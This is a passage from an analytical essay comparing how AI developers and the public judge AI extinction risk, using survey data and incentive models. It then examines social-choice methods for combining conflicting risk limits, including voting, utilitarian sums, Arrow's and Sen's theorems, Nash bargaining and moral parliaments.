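A few pollsters have asked directly about extinction. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a survey of 3,543 Australians from 2 to 4 October 2025. One in four believed AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from one in five in 2023. This measures a belief, but only roughly, because people who put the chance at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both have answered yes.

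### How experts compare with the public

AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 who answered this question. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public believes.

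Many researchers also want more caution. In a survey described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar 2016 survey. Researchers may disagree partly because they know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. That points to a difference in beliefs, but the concern could come first, since people who worry about a danger are more likely to read about it.

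Brauner and colleagues put the same questions to 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. They judged how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The average ratings, on a scale from −100 to 100, were as follows.

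| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Experts and the public also weigh risks and benefits differently. Perceived benefit influences experts' overall judgments about 3.2 times as much as perceived risk does, but it influences the public's judgments only about twice as much. This looks like a difference in values, because the experts seem less troubled by the risks they do see.

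It explains very little of the gap between the two groups, however. Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation to each group's answers. With the ratings written as fractions, so that 35 becomes 0.35, the equations are:

experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts who saw the same risks and benefits as the public would apparently like AI no better than the public does. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives −0.20, almost exactly the public's own verdict. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives about zero, slightly more favourable than the experts' own −0.04.

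This is the best evidence that the gap lies mainly in what people expect from AI, but it has two weaknesses. First, ratings of risk and usefulness also reflect values. Two people may expect an AI system to collect the same personal data, but the one who cares more about privacy will call it riskier. Second, the experts were a small group of academics, mostly in Germany, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and published email addresses, and people who build AI for a living may answer differently.

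Compared with the experts, members of the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control, and they were less confident that it would improve people's health. These differences in belief would make the public more cautious even if the two groups had the same values.

People would not necessarily agree with the experts if they knew more. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT considered AI riskier. They also cite a 2007 comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, in which differences in knowledge did not fully explain the gap between the two groups and value judgements played a part.

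*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to measuring the values that worry critics of the industry. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to rate statements about AI systems with experiences of their own, on a scale from −2 to 2. Both groups disagreed that governments should never regulate such systems (−1.17 for researchers and −0.99 for the public) and that developers should never adopt safeguards (−1.17 and −1.36). Researchers were nearly neutral (0.06) on whether developers should actively try to build such systems. As a group, researchers don't seem eager to create successors to humanity, though a neutral average can hide a few who are.

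### The people who run the companies

There is much less evidence about the staff of leading AI companies. No published survey seems to ask them how much weight they give to future generations or what chance of catastrophe they would accept. Critch's figures on how many AI professionals would accept human extinction are his own estimates. Even large expert studies include few insiders. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 international experts in late 2025, but only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

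The leaders' public statements are a partial substitute. Growiec and Prettner note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have mentioned figures of roughly 10 to 25 percent for the risk of an AI catastrophe. These figures are higher than the median researcher's 5 percent and far above the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. In March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

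If these leaders meant what they said, they are going ahead despite believing that AI is unsafe. A low estimate of the risk can explain the attitude of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, whose figure Growiec and Prettner list as below 0.01 percent. But someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and keeps building must accept more risk than most people would, have something to gain that most people do not, or believe that stopping would make little difference.

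### Tracing arguments to their roots

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed podcast interviews rather than polling people. They used the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026 and feature long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. They used large language models to extract each guest's arguments about the risks of AI. DeepSeek and Claude each did every task separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and produced the final version.

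The models listed the premises behind each conclusion a guest had reached, including unstated ones, and sorted them into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other, and the models searched these pairs for premises that could not both be true. A disagreement counted as a root if it did not depend on another disagreement in the same pair.

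One pair is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that safety measures can keep pace and good AI systems can counter bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and thinks nobody gets a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree at root about how quickly AI will advance, whether people could recover from a failure, and whether the history of earlier technologies is a useful guide.

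Across all the contradictory pairs on existential risk, the average shares of root disagreements were as follows.

| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 4% |

On these figures, about 85 percent of the disagreement concerns beliefs. Values made up nearly 17 percent of the premises but only 11 percent of the root disagreements, so the speakers disagreed about values less often than they appealed to them. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts talked for months, also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models.

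The method can detect conflicts over values where they exist. In arguments about AI companions and human relationships, a third of the disagreements were about values, although that sample was small. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments against the source, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

But the way Koçak and colleagues formed their pairs favours beliefs. An optimist who concludes that the risks are manageable and a pessimist who concludes that nobody can control superintelligence disagree about what will happen, so most of their reasons will be causes and forecasts. Values would probably have played a larger part if the pairs had consisted of conclusions about how much danger to accept. An example from the debate on jobs suggests this. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the change is worth the harm to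 social stability and whether it calls for urgent action. Two of their four root disagreements concern values.

The models would also find no contradiction between two people who both call extinction unacceptable, even if one would accept a 2 percent risk of it and the other 33 percent. The podcast's guests are not a sample of the public, and the study groups them by how optimistic they are, not by whether they build AI. The study is good evidence that experts who disagree about the size of the danger mostly differ in beliefs, but it provides little evidence about whether developers would accept more danger than other people.

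Koçak and colleagues fear that disagreements about forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity and become much harder to resolve. The reversal between Democrats and Republicans in the Rutgers survey may be an early sign of this, although both parties still favour strict regulation.

### Sharing the public's values and still taking the risk

People with the same values and the same estimate of the danger can act differently if they have different things to gain. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022; primary author Katja Grace) applies this idea to AI. In one of its examples, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. They believe such AI systems are gradually taking power from humanity, and they care about that. But their own choice adds almost nothing to the problem, so they hire the AI lawyer.

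In another of her examples, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet. They think there is a 1 percent chance that it will endanger humanity. They value humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their career. To them, the expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of the value of their career, while calling off the project would badly damage that career. Most of the loss would fall on other people, so they take more risk than would be best for everyone.

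Grace adds that the temptation grows when people expect others to go ahead anyway. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this expectation can make. Suppose an executive and a citizen agree about everything, and both assign a utility of 0 to death, 100 to life as it is, and 102 to life after a successful AI. By the earlier formula for the acceptable-risk threshold, each would accept a risk of about 2 percent.

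If the executive's company builds the AI, she also gains wealth and influence worth another 3 to her, which raises her limit to nearly 5 percent. Now suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will build an equally dangerous system if she refuses. With d as the probability of catastrophe, her choices are worth

building: (1 − d) × 105

refusing: 0.8 × (1 − d) × 102 + 0.2 × 100

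and she should build at any risk below about 15 percent. If she is 90 percent sure of the rival, her limit is 24 percent. An outsider who watched her accept a 14 percent risk might conclude that she cared much less than the citizen about human survival. In fact the citizen would do the same in her position.

The rival affects her limit in this example only because of her personal gain. Without that gain, her limit would stay at 2 percent however likely the rival was to go ahead, because refusing would still prevent some of the danger and she would lose only her share of the public benefit. So "someone else will build it anyway" is a weak defence for a developer who claims no private interest in building it first.

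The defence is much stronger if she believes her own system would be safer. Suppose she gains nothing personally but thinks the rival's system would be twice as dangerous as hers, and still sees an 80 percent chance that the rival will build it. She should then go ahead even if her own system carries a 50 percent risk. Coxon says Anthropic believes it is the only responsible laboratory, and a belief like this could lead people with ordinary values to take enormous risks. Outsiders can test this belief by comparing the companies' safety records and asking rivals whether they would stop too.

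Some evidence suggests that competition matters. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Executives would have much more reason to ask for this if they feared losing to a rival than if they were content with a high risk. The evidence is only moderate, because asking for regulation is easy and new rules might also burden smaller competitors.

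Saeri and colleagues consulted experts about 24 AI risks. The experts ranked competition as one of the five most severe, and put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent if companies and governments continued as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, while developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as a form of moral hazard, in which people take less care because others bear the harm.

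In an earlier poll of 2,064 American adults, from 13 to 15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78 percent thought AI companies were pushing the technology to give themselves more power. Seventy-one percent thought the companies were doing so to make scientific and medical advances, so many people must have believed both.

The explanation from incentives has its own difficulties. Jones's models imply that more money is worth little to people who are already rich, so the gain for a billionaire would have to be mostly influence, fame or the pleasure of the work. Grace also expected many disasters to come decades after the decision, leaving the people responsible plenty of time to enjoy the rewards. But if a catastrophe came within a few years, they and their families would die with everyone else. The calculation above already assumes they would die, which is why the executive's limit stays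 well below certainty.

Someone who endangers 8 billion people for the sake of a career may still have ordinary values. Most people care much more about themselves than about strangers, and Grace notes that they rarely give large amounts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. The public may differ from the executive mainly in never having had the chance to make such a trade. If so, changing the rules would help more than choosing more ethical executives. An enforceable limit on every company would lower the risk that the executive in the example accepts from 15 percent to about 5, and removing her private gain would lower it to 2, even if her values and beliefs stayed the same.

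### A survey that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to tell the public and AI developers the same odds and benefits, then ask which risks they would accept. Nobody seems to have done this. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) describes the closest study, a survey of 933 Australians. Of these, 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about one in 30 million per flight. A 5 percent chance of extinction would expose each person to about the same risk of death as 1.5 million such flights. According to Noetel (2026), nine in ten also said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust in AI.

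These Australians were setting a safety standard for AI, and the published question did not mention any benefit they would get for accepting a lower one. A person might want AI to be as safe as flying and still accept more risk for a cure for cancer. The survey also had no comparison group of developers, who might have given the same answer.

Regulators have set numerical limits for other dangers, and examples such as those listed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) could help people understand the choices about AI risk. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death from each plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which calls for public deliberation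 on acceptable failure rates, no major jurisdiction has publicly chosen such a figure for AI.

A better survey might ask whether anyone should build an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone but will otherwise cure most diseases within ten years. If nobody builds it, life will continue much as it is now. Different respondents would see different probabilities, from one in a million to one in five, and different benefits, such as higher incomes or much longer lives. The probability at which half of a group says no is a rough measure of that group's threshold for acceptable risk.

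The researchers would separately ask what each person thinks the real danger is. They would also repeat the choice with a personal reward for the respondent, and again with a rival who would probably build the system anyway. Each explanation implies a different pattern of answers.

| Main source of the gap | Limits at the same stated odds | Estimates of the real danger | Effect of adding a reward or a rival |
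|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Similar | Different | Similar in both groups |
| Values | Different | Similar | The original gap remains |
| Incentives | Similar | Similar | Limits rise in both groups |

The public and AI developers probably differ in both values and beliefs, and the survey could estimate how much each contributes. It could also identify which values differ. If people object much more to a 1 percent chance that everyone dies than to the certain death of 1 percent of the population, they care about something beyond their own chance of survival, perhaps future generations or the continuation of humanity. If developers accept more risk for longer lives but not for higher incomes, they may share Turchin's wish to live indefinitely.

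Such a survey would be hard to do well. Some respondents would not believe the stated odds and would use their own, so the researchers should ask afterwards what chance of disaster people had in mind. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million, though comparisons with flights or nuclear plants might help. Many would also never have considered the question before, so a citizens' assembly could put the same choices to its members before and after they heard from experts.

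Company staff would need a guarantee of anonymity, since they could lose their jobs for admitting to an unusually high limit. The researchers would also need nearly 400 people in each group to detect reliably that 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other accept a given risk. The large AI companies have enough employees for that, but only a handful of people make the final decisions, and the average employee may not think as they do. Those decision-makers could instead state their limits publicly, as Aaronson did, and an executive who is willing to give interviewers a risk estimate of 20 percent can also give them a limit.

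## Combining conflicting values: votes, sums of welfare and bargains

Even if every executive and citizen honestly stated the most risk they would accept, someone would still have to combine those limits into one decision, because people cannot each have their own level of extinction risk. An aggregation rule is a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one collective choice. Different rules can give opposite answers from the same preferences.

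Imagine 100 people must decide together whether to launch an AI that has a 10 percent chance of killing them all, and they agree on that figure. Ten of them would accept a risk of up to 40 percent, 35 would accept up to 12 percent, and 55 would accept no more than 2 percent. In a majority vote, they refuse by 55 to 45. They also refuse if the launch needs everyone's consent.

Unlike a vote, a sum of expected utilities takes account of how much each person stands to gain or lose. If death has a utility of 0 and each person's present life has a utility of 1, the earlier formula for the acceptable-risk threshold implies that a person with a threshold of t gains t/(1 − t) from a successful launch.

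| People | Limit | Utility of life after success | Expected change for each | Expected change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1.67 | +0.50 | +5.0 |
| 35 | 12% | 1.14 | +0.02 | +0.8 |
| 55 | 2% | 1.02 | −0.08 | −4.5 |

The total rises by about 1.3, so the group should launch. But suppose we instead measure each person's utility from 0 for death to 1 for the best outcome, which is life after a successful launch. Present life is then worth 0.6 to each of the ten, 0.88 to each of the 35 and 0.98 to each of the 55, while launching is worth 0.9 to everybody. Launching gives the ten a combined gain of 3 and the 35 a combined gain of 0.7, but the 55 lose a combined 4.4. The total falls by 0.7, so the group should not launch.

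Each person would make the same choices on either scale. Changing the scale alters only the comparison between people, but that is enough to reverse the decision.

### What the scale assumes

The first scale assumes that everyone's present life is equally good and that the ten have far more to look forward to. On the second, everyone's life after a successful launch is equally good, and the ten are worse off now. Either could explain a limit of 40 percent, since a healthy person who longs to live for centuries might have that limit, and so might a woman with advanced cancer. To choose between the scales, we would need to know why the ten accept so much risk, which we can't infer from their limits alone.

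A rule that prioritizes the worst-off person is just as sensitive to the scale, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the group judges each option by the lowest expected utility anyone has under it, a rule close to Rawls's idea of justice. On the first scale, refusing leaves everyone at 1 and launching leaves the cautious at 0.92, so the group should refuse. On the second, refusing leaves the ten at 0.6 and launching raises them to 0.9, so the group should launch.

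The highest risk that the group would accept under each rule is as follows.

| Rule | Highest risk | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person may launch | 40% | Launch |
| Worst-off person's prospects, best outcomes equal | 40% | Launch |
| Sum of utilities, present lives equal | 11.2% | Launch |
| Sum of utilities, best outcomes equal | 9.3% | Refuse |
| Worst-off person's prospects, present lives equal | 2% | Refuse |
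| Majority vote | 2% | Refuse |
| Everyone must agree | 2% | Refuse |

The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of collective choice, thought that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that such comparisons are hard to justify if welfare is a private feeling, but easier to justify if it consists of things such as health and resources.

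A scale that runs from each person's worst outcome to their best doesn't require knowing anyone's mental states, but it may be unfair. It treats a person who is content with cheap food and a person who is satisfied only by caviar as equally well off. In the AI example, it gives a person whose life would improve by 2 percent the same top score as one whose life would improve by two-thirds.

Philosophers who try to compare rival moral theories face the same problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists five ways to put theories on a common scale. It reports no consensus on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything. One way makes the distance between the best and worst outcomes the same for every theory, as the second scale does. Another does this for two chosen outcomes, as the first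 scale does with death and present life.

Sums also reward exaggeration. On the first scale, one person who claimed to accept a 99 percent risk would add 89 to the total. The other 99 people would together subtract only 9.9 if they all claimed to accept no risk. The second scale limits the damage, but one person who claimed to accept any risk, however high, would still cancel out nine who claimed to accept none. A legislature that wanted to add up welfare would do better to use measures it can check, such as years of healthy life and income, than to ask people for their utilities.

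Voting on a limit is much harder to manipulate. Suppose the 100 people vote on the highest risk that anyone may take, and each prefers limits closer to their own. The middle voter's limit, here 2 percent, then beats every other proposal. An enthusiast who claims to accept 99 percent instead of 40 doesn't change the result, because the middle voter stays the same.

The drawback of majority voting is that it ignores how strongly people feel. If 51 people would accept a risk of at most 9 percent and 49 would accept up to 90 percent, the majority would refuse a 10 percent risk. On the first scale, each of the 51 avoids a loss of about 0.01, while each of the 49 misses a gain of 8.

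### More than two options

A vote on whether to launch has only two answers. In practice, people could also delay the launch, and they may disagree about whether delay would help. Suppose the 100 people choose between launching now, pausing for 30 years and banning the AI for good.

- The 45 who would accept a 10 percent risk expect to be dead or very old in 30 years. They want to launch now, but would rather have a pause than a ban for their grandchildren's sake.
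- Thirty of the cautious people expect a pause to make the AI safe enough for them. They prefer the pause, then the ban, then launching now.
- The other 25 want a ban. They expect a pause to end in a secret and more dangerous launch, so they would rather launch now than pause.

Launching now beats the pause by 70 votes to 30, the pause beats the ban by 75 to 25, and the ban beats launching now by 55 to 45. Whichever option the group chooses, a majority prefers another, a problem Condorcet discovered.

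Whoever sets the order of the votes, such as a company or a committee chair, can therefore decide the result, even if every vote is an honest majority vote. If the group first chooses between launching and pausing, and then between the winner and a ban, the ban wins. If it starts with pausing and the ban, launching wins. If it starts with launching and the ban, pausing wins.

Arrow proved that no other voting rule fully solves the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, he asked for a rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

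- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second, as the example shows. It meets all five in a yes-or-no vote, because two options cannot form a cycle and there is no third option to interfere. But somebody has to reduce the many possible AI policies to two, and that person may have more influence than any voter.

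One way out is to drop the first condition. If all 100 people ranked the options by how much risk they allow, nobody would put the pause last, since it lies between the extremes. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the 25 who want a ban made the pause their second choice, it would beat launching by 55 to 45 and the ban by 75 to 25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some experimental evidence that discussion moves people's preferences in this direction, which is another reason to hold a citizens' assembly before a vote. Here the discussion would need to settle the factual question of whether a pause would lead to a secret launch.

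The fourth condition is the most disputed. Under the Borda count, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. Launching now gets 215 points, the pause 205 and the ban 180. If the 45 supporters of launching moved the pause below the ban, the ban would get 225 points and win, although nobody had changed their mind about launching versus a ban. The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, because if the 45 really liked the pause least, they could get the launch they want by pretending to like the ban least.

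Maskin (2022), in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, thinks the fourth condition is too strict, partly because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker version that avoids the impossibility. But rankings measure strength of feeling only crudely, since a person who ranks launching last may think it slightly worse than a pause or far worse.

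Voters could instead grade each option, from "excellent" to "terrible", and the group could choose the option with the highest median grade. This meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, provided that people mean the same thing by the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a similar impossibility result returns if people use very different standards. "Acceptable" has this problem, since some of the 100 people would apply it to a 40 percent risk and others to nothing above 2 percent.

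Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility remains even if an aggregation rule uses people's exact utilities, unless we can also compare utilities between people. Avoiding the impossibility this way therefore requires choosing a common scale for those utilities.

### Rights and unanimity

Giving everyone a private sphere in which nobody else's preferences count may not avoid these difficulties. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even a very weak right of this kind can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences. His examples of private matters include whether a person sleeps on their back or their belly.

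In his best-known case, two men called Lewd and Prude consider who, if anyone, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he reads it himself, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular.

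Some philosophers reply that a liberal society may disregard the two men's preferences because they are meddlesome. Others object to treating a right as a power over society's ranking of outcomes. On their view, each man has the right to choose whether to read, whatever anyone thinks of the result. The second reply is more natural, because people can respect Prude's right without ranking his choice above every alternative.

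The same conflict could arise after a successful launch if we replace the book with a treatment that stops ageing. The launch itself is a harder case because no part of it is private to any one person. If each of the 55 cautious people and each of the ten enthusiasts has the right to decide whether it goes ahead, their rights immediately contradict each other. A right not to be exposed to the risk avoids this by giving only objectors a veto, but that brings back the rule that everyone must agree.

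### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

John Harsanyi offered the best-known argument for adding up utilities. His 1955 theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, that the preferences of the group, or of someone judging on its behalf, do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If the group also prefers whatever everyone prefers, one person's liking for an option can't count against it.

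This result is striking because the premises seem modest and none of them concerns maximising total happiness. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Both sums for the 100 people satisfy it. The second is the first with each enthusiast weighted by 0.6, each of the 35 by 0.88 and each cautious person by 0.98. A group could therefore accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still not know whether to launch.

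Sen and the economist John Weymark also dispute that the theorem supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, but this kind of utility function represents a person's choices between gambles, which may not measure that. For example, standard theory gives the two coffee drinkers described earlier the same utilities, although only one of them has little use for a second cup. Harsanyi thought these utilities measure how much people care about outcomes, and that we can compare them between people by imagining ourselves in another person's place with that person's tastes. Without an assumption like this, his theorem shows only that the group's decisions must have the mathematical form of a sum.

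The second premise can also be questioned. A group might reasonably be cautious in Buchak's sense when the worse outcome is its own extinction. The economist Peter Diamond objected on grounds of fairness. If two people equally need the only dose of a medicine, a group that follows expected utility theory has no reason to prefer tossing a coin to simply giving one of them the dose. Most of us would prefer the coin. Diamond's objection applies less strongly to an extinction risk, which falls on everyone equally, than to an unequal division of what AI produces.

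### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. When they do not, even a unanimous decision can be a mistake. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. There may be no single estimate of the odds that would justify the fight to both.

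Suppose an executive and an engineer are considering a new AI. The executive wants humans to stay in charge, while the engineer, a successionist, wants AI to replace them. Each values the outcome they want at 1, the other outcome at −5 and not building the AI at 0. The executive is 90 percent sure that humans will stay in charge, and the engineer is 90 percent sure that they will not. Each therefore expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 and votes to build.

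The executive and the engineer agree to build only because they disagree about both what will happen and what would be good. If they agreed on the odds, at least one would vote against building. The executive should want to build only if the chance of human control is above 83 percent, and the engineer only if it is below 17 percent. Their expected utilities sum to −4 at any probability they share.

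Any rule that respects unanimous preferences would have them go ahead. Mongin and others proved more generally that when people differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, a group usually cannot respect every unanimous preference while holding one consistent set of beliefs and one consistent set of values, unless it follows a single person.

In such a conflict, it is better to give up unanimity. The executive and the engineer may both have consented, so neither wrongs the other, but their agreement is poor evidence that the project is good. The same is true of a coalition of investors, officials and researchers who all favour a launch. If they first agreed on one estimate of each outcome, their votes would show whether they want the same thing. Experts could supply the estimate and voters could set the limit, as described earlier.

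### Bargaining and the default

Instead of looking for the correct way to add up preferences, people can bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who can both gain from an agreement. For each possible deal, take what each party would gain compared with having no agreement, and multiply the two gains. The parties should choose the deal with the largest product:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

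Here u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities under the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they fail to agree. Doubling all of one party's utilities would double the product for every deal, so the best deal would stay the same. Nash's solution therefore doesn't require comparing utilities between people, which removes the problem of scale.

The result no longer depends on the scale, but it does depend on what each side would get without a deal. Suppose a developer and the public are dividing 100 units of the wealth that AI will create, and each values every unit equally. If both would get nothing without a deal, the solution is a 50–50 split. If the developer could keep 80 units without a deal and the public would get none, the solution is 90 for the developer and 10 for the public. Nash's formula describes what reasonable bargainers might accept given their power, but doesn't address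 whether they ought to have that power.

The effect is even greater for the 100 people. If nobody may launch without a deal, the 55 cautious people can refuse, since they lose from any launch at a 10 percent risk, and the enthusiasts must make them an offer. If the ten enthusiasts own the AI and may launch whenever they like, the cautious must offer them something not to launch. Bargaining therefore cannot settle who has the right to decide, because that right has to be in place before the bargaining starts.

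On the first scale, each cautious person would need an extra 0.09 units of utility after a successful launch to make up for the risk, or about 5 in total. The 45 enthusiasts could give up 6.4 between them and still be better off than without the launch. If they could transfer utility like money, all 100 people could agree to a launch that a majority now opposes.

But they can only offer things such as wealth, which may not be enough. In the earlier example, a person with a γ of 3 would refuse a 10 percent risk of death even for infinite wealth. People would also have to trust the developer to pay. If no payment can persuade the other side, the default stays in place.

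### Why resources are easier to divide

Some bargains about AI look much more promising. Toby Ord uses "moral trade" to mean an exchange that people with different moral views each think makes the world better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of Annie, who cares a great deal about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both are pleased.

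The gains from bargaining could be enormous if humanity ever settles space. Most people might be content with a happy and varied civilisation in our own galaxy. A small group of total utilitarians could then fill the other galaxies with as much well-being as possible, and both sides would get nearly everything they wanted.

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses a similar compromise between humans and "super-beneficiaries", which are very efficient digital minds. It compares giving all resources to humans, giving them all to the digital minds, and giving 99.99 percent to the digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. A total utilitarian should consider the last option almost as good as the second. Humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as having everything, because AI would have made the total resources so much larger. Voting would be a poor way to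 reach such a division, since a digital mind that could copy itself could also multiply its votes.

These deals work because resources can go to different people for different uses, and because most people's wants are limited. Neither condition helps with an extinction risk. The group cannot give the ten enthusiasts a 40 percent risk and the 55 cautious people a 2 percent risk from the same launch. Nor can it compensate the cautious people with a separate planet if the AI could reach them there.

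Timing is a further problem. Forethought expects superintelligence to make trade easier by enforcing contracts that nobody can break, but people would have that help only after taking the risk of building superintelligence. Until then, an enthusiast's promise to share the galaxies depends on ordinary laws and the good faith of whoever controls the AI.

People can still compromise over the date of a launch, the amount of testing and the level of risk. Their priorities may also differ enough for them to trade. Sick people and longtermists, for example, might both prefer a delay, with more money for safer medical research, to either a race or a complete halt. A successionist who cares about the next billion years would lose very little by waiting 20 more years.

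Compromise has limits even over resources. On some moral views, every additional galaxy is worth as much as the first, and people who hold two different views of this kind can offer each other little unless the same use of resources satisfies both. Trade can be harder between people whose views are similar. Forethought imagines two people who both value worship above all but believe in different gods. Each may find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with the other, because no act of worship serves both gods.

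If people bargained today, many might settle for long life, comfort and safety. Once they were rich, they might still want only things they could never have enough of, and agreement would be harder. This is some reason to make early commitments about sharing, provided they don't make a launch seem safe.

Threats are the worst possibility. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Bob would then be worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. On moral views that weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. A system for dividing resources therefore needs to prevent extortion as well as enforce deals.

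### A parliament of values

The moral parliament gives minority values some influence without letting them block everything. Bostrom and Ord developed it for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. We can extend it to a society by giving groups seats in proportion to their numbers.

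Under ordinary majority voting, 55 cautious delegates could ignore the other 45. Bostrom suggests that delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In the 100-person example, this lottery would give the launch a 45 percent chance of going ahead, and so an overall extinction risk of 4.5 percent.

Everyone could do better than the lottery if the group agreed to launch later, once the risk had fallen to 5 percent. Each cautious person would expect to lose 0.03 instead of 0.04, and each enthusiast would expect to gain 0.58 instead of 0.23, leaving aside any losses from waiting. The 35 people in the middle would also gain. Because the alternative is the lottery, all of them have a reason to support the safer launch.

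This is an attractive way to find compromises over taxes or land, but less so here, because the cautious majority would still bear a 5 percent risk, two and a half times the most they are willing to accept. They would agree only under the threat of a lottery that they could have voted down. A society has good reason to protect minorities from majorities, but that reason is much weaker when the minority wants to expose the majority to a risk of death.

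### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky's more ambitious proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have a superintelligence work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where those wishes agreed. Where people still disagreed fundamentally, it would look for shared principles for handling disagreement.

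Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would include all living humans. They defend this as the obvious point on which people with different interests could agree, rather than as an ideal. Animals and future people would count insofar as living humans care about them, or would care if they knew more.

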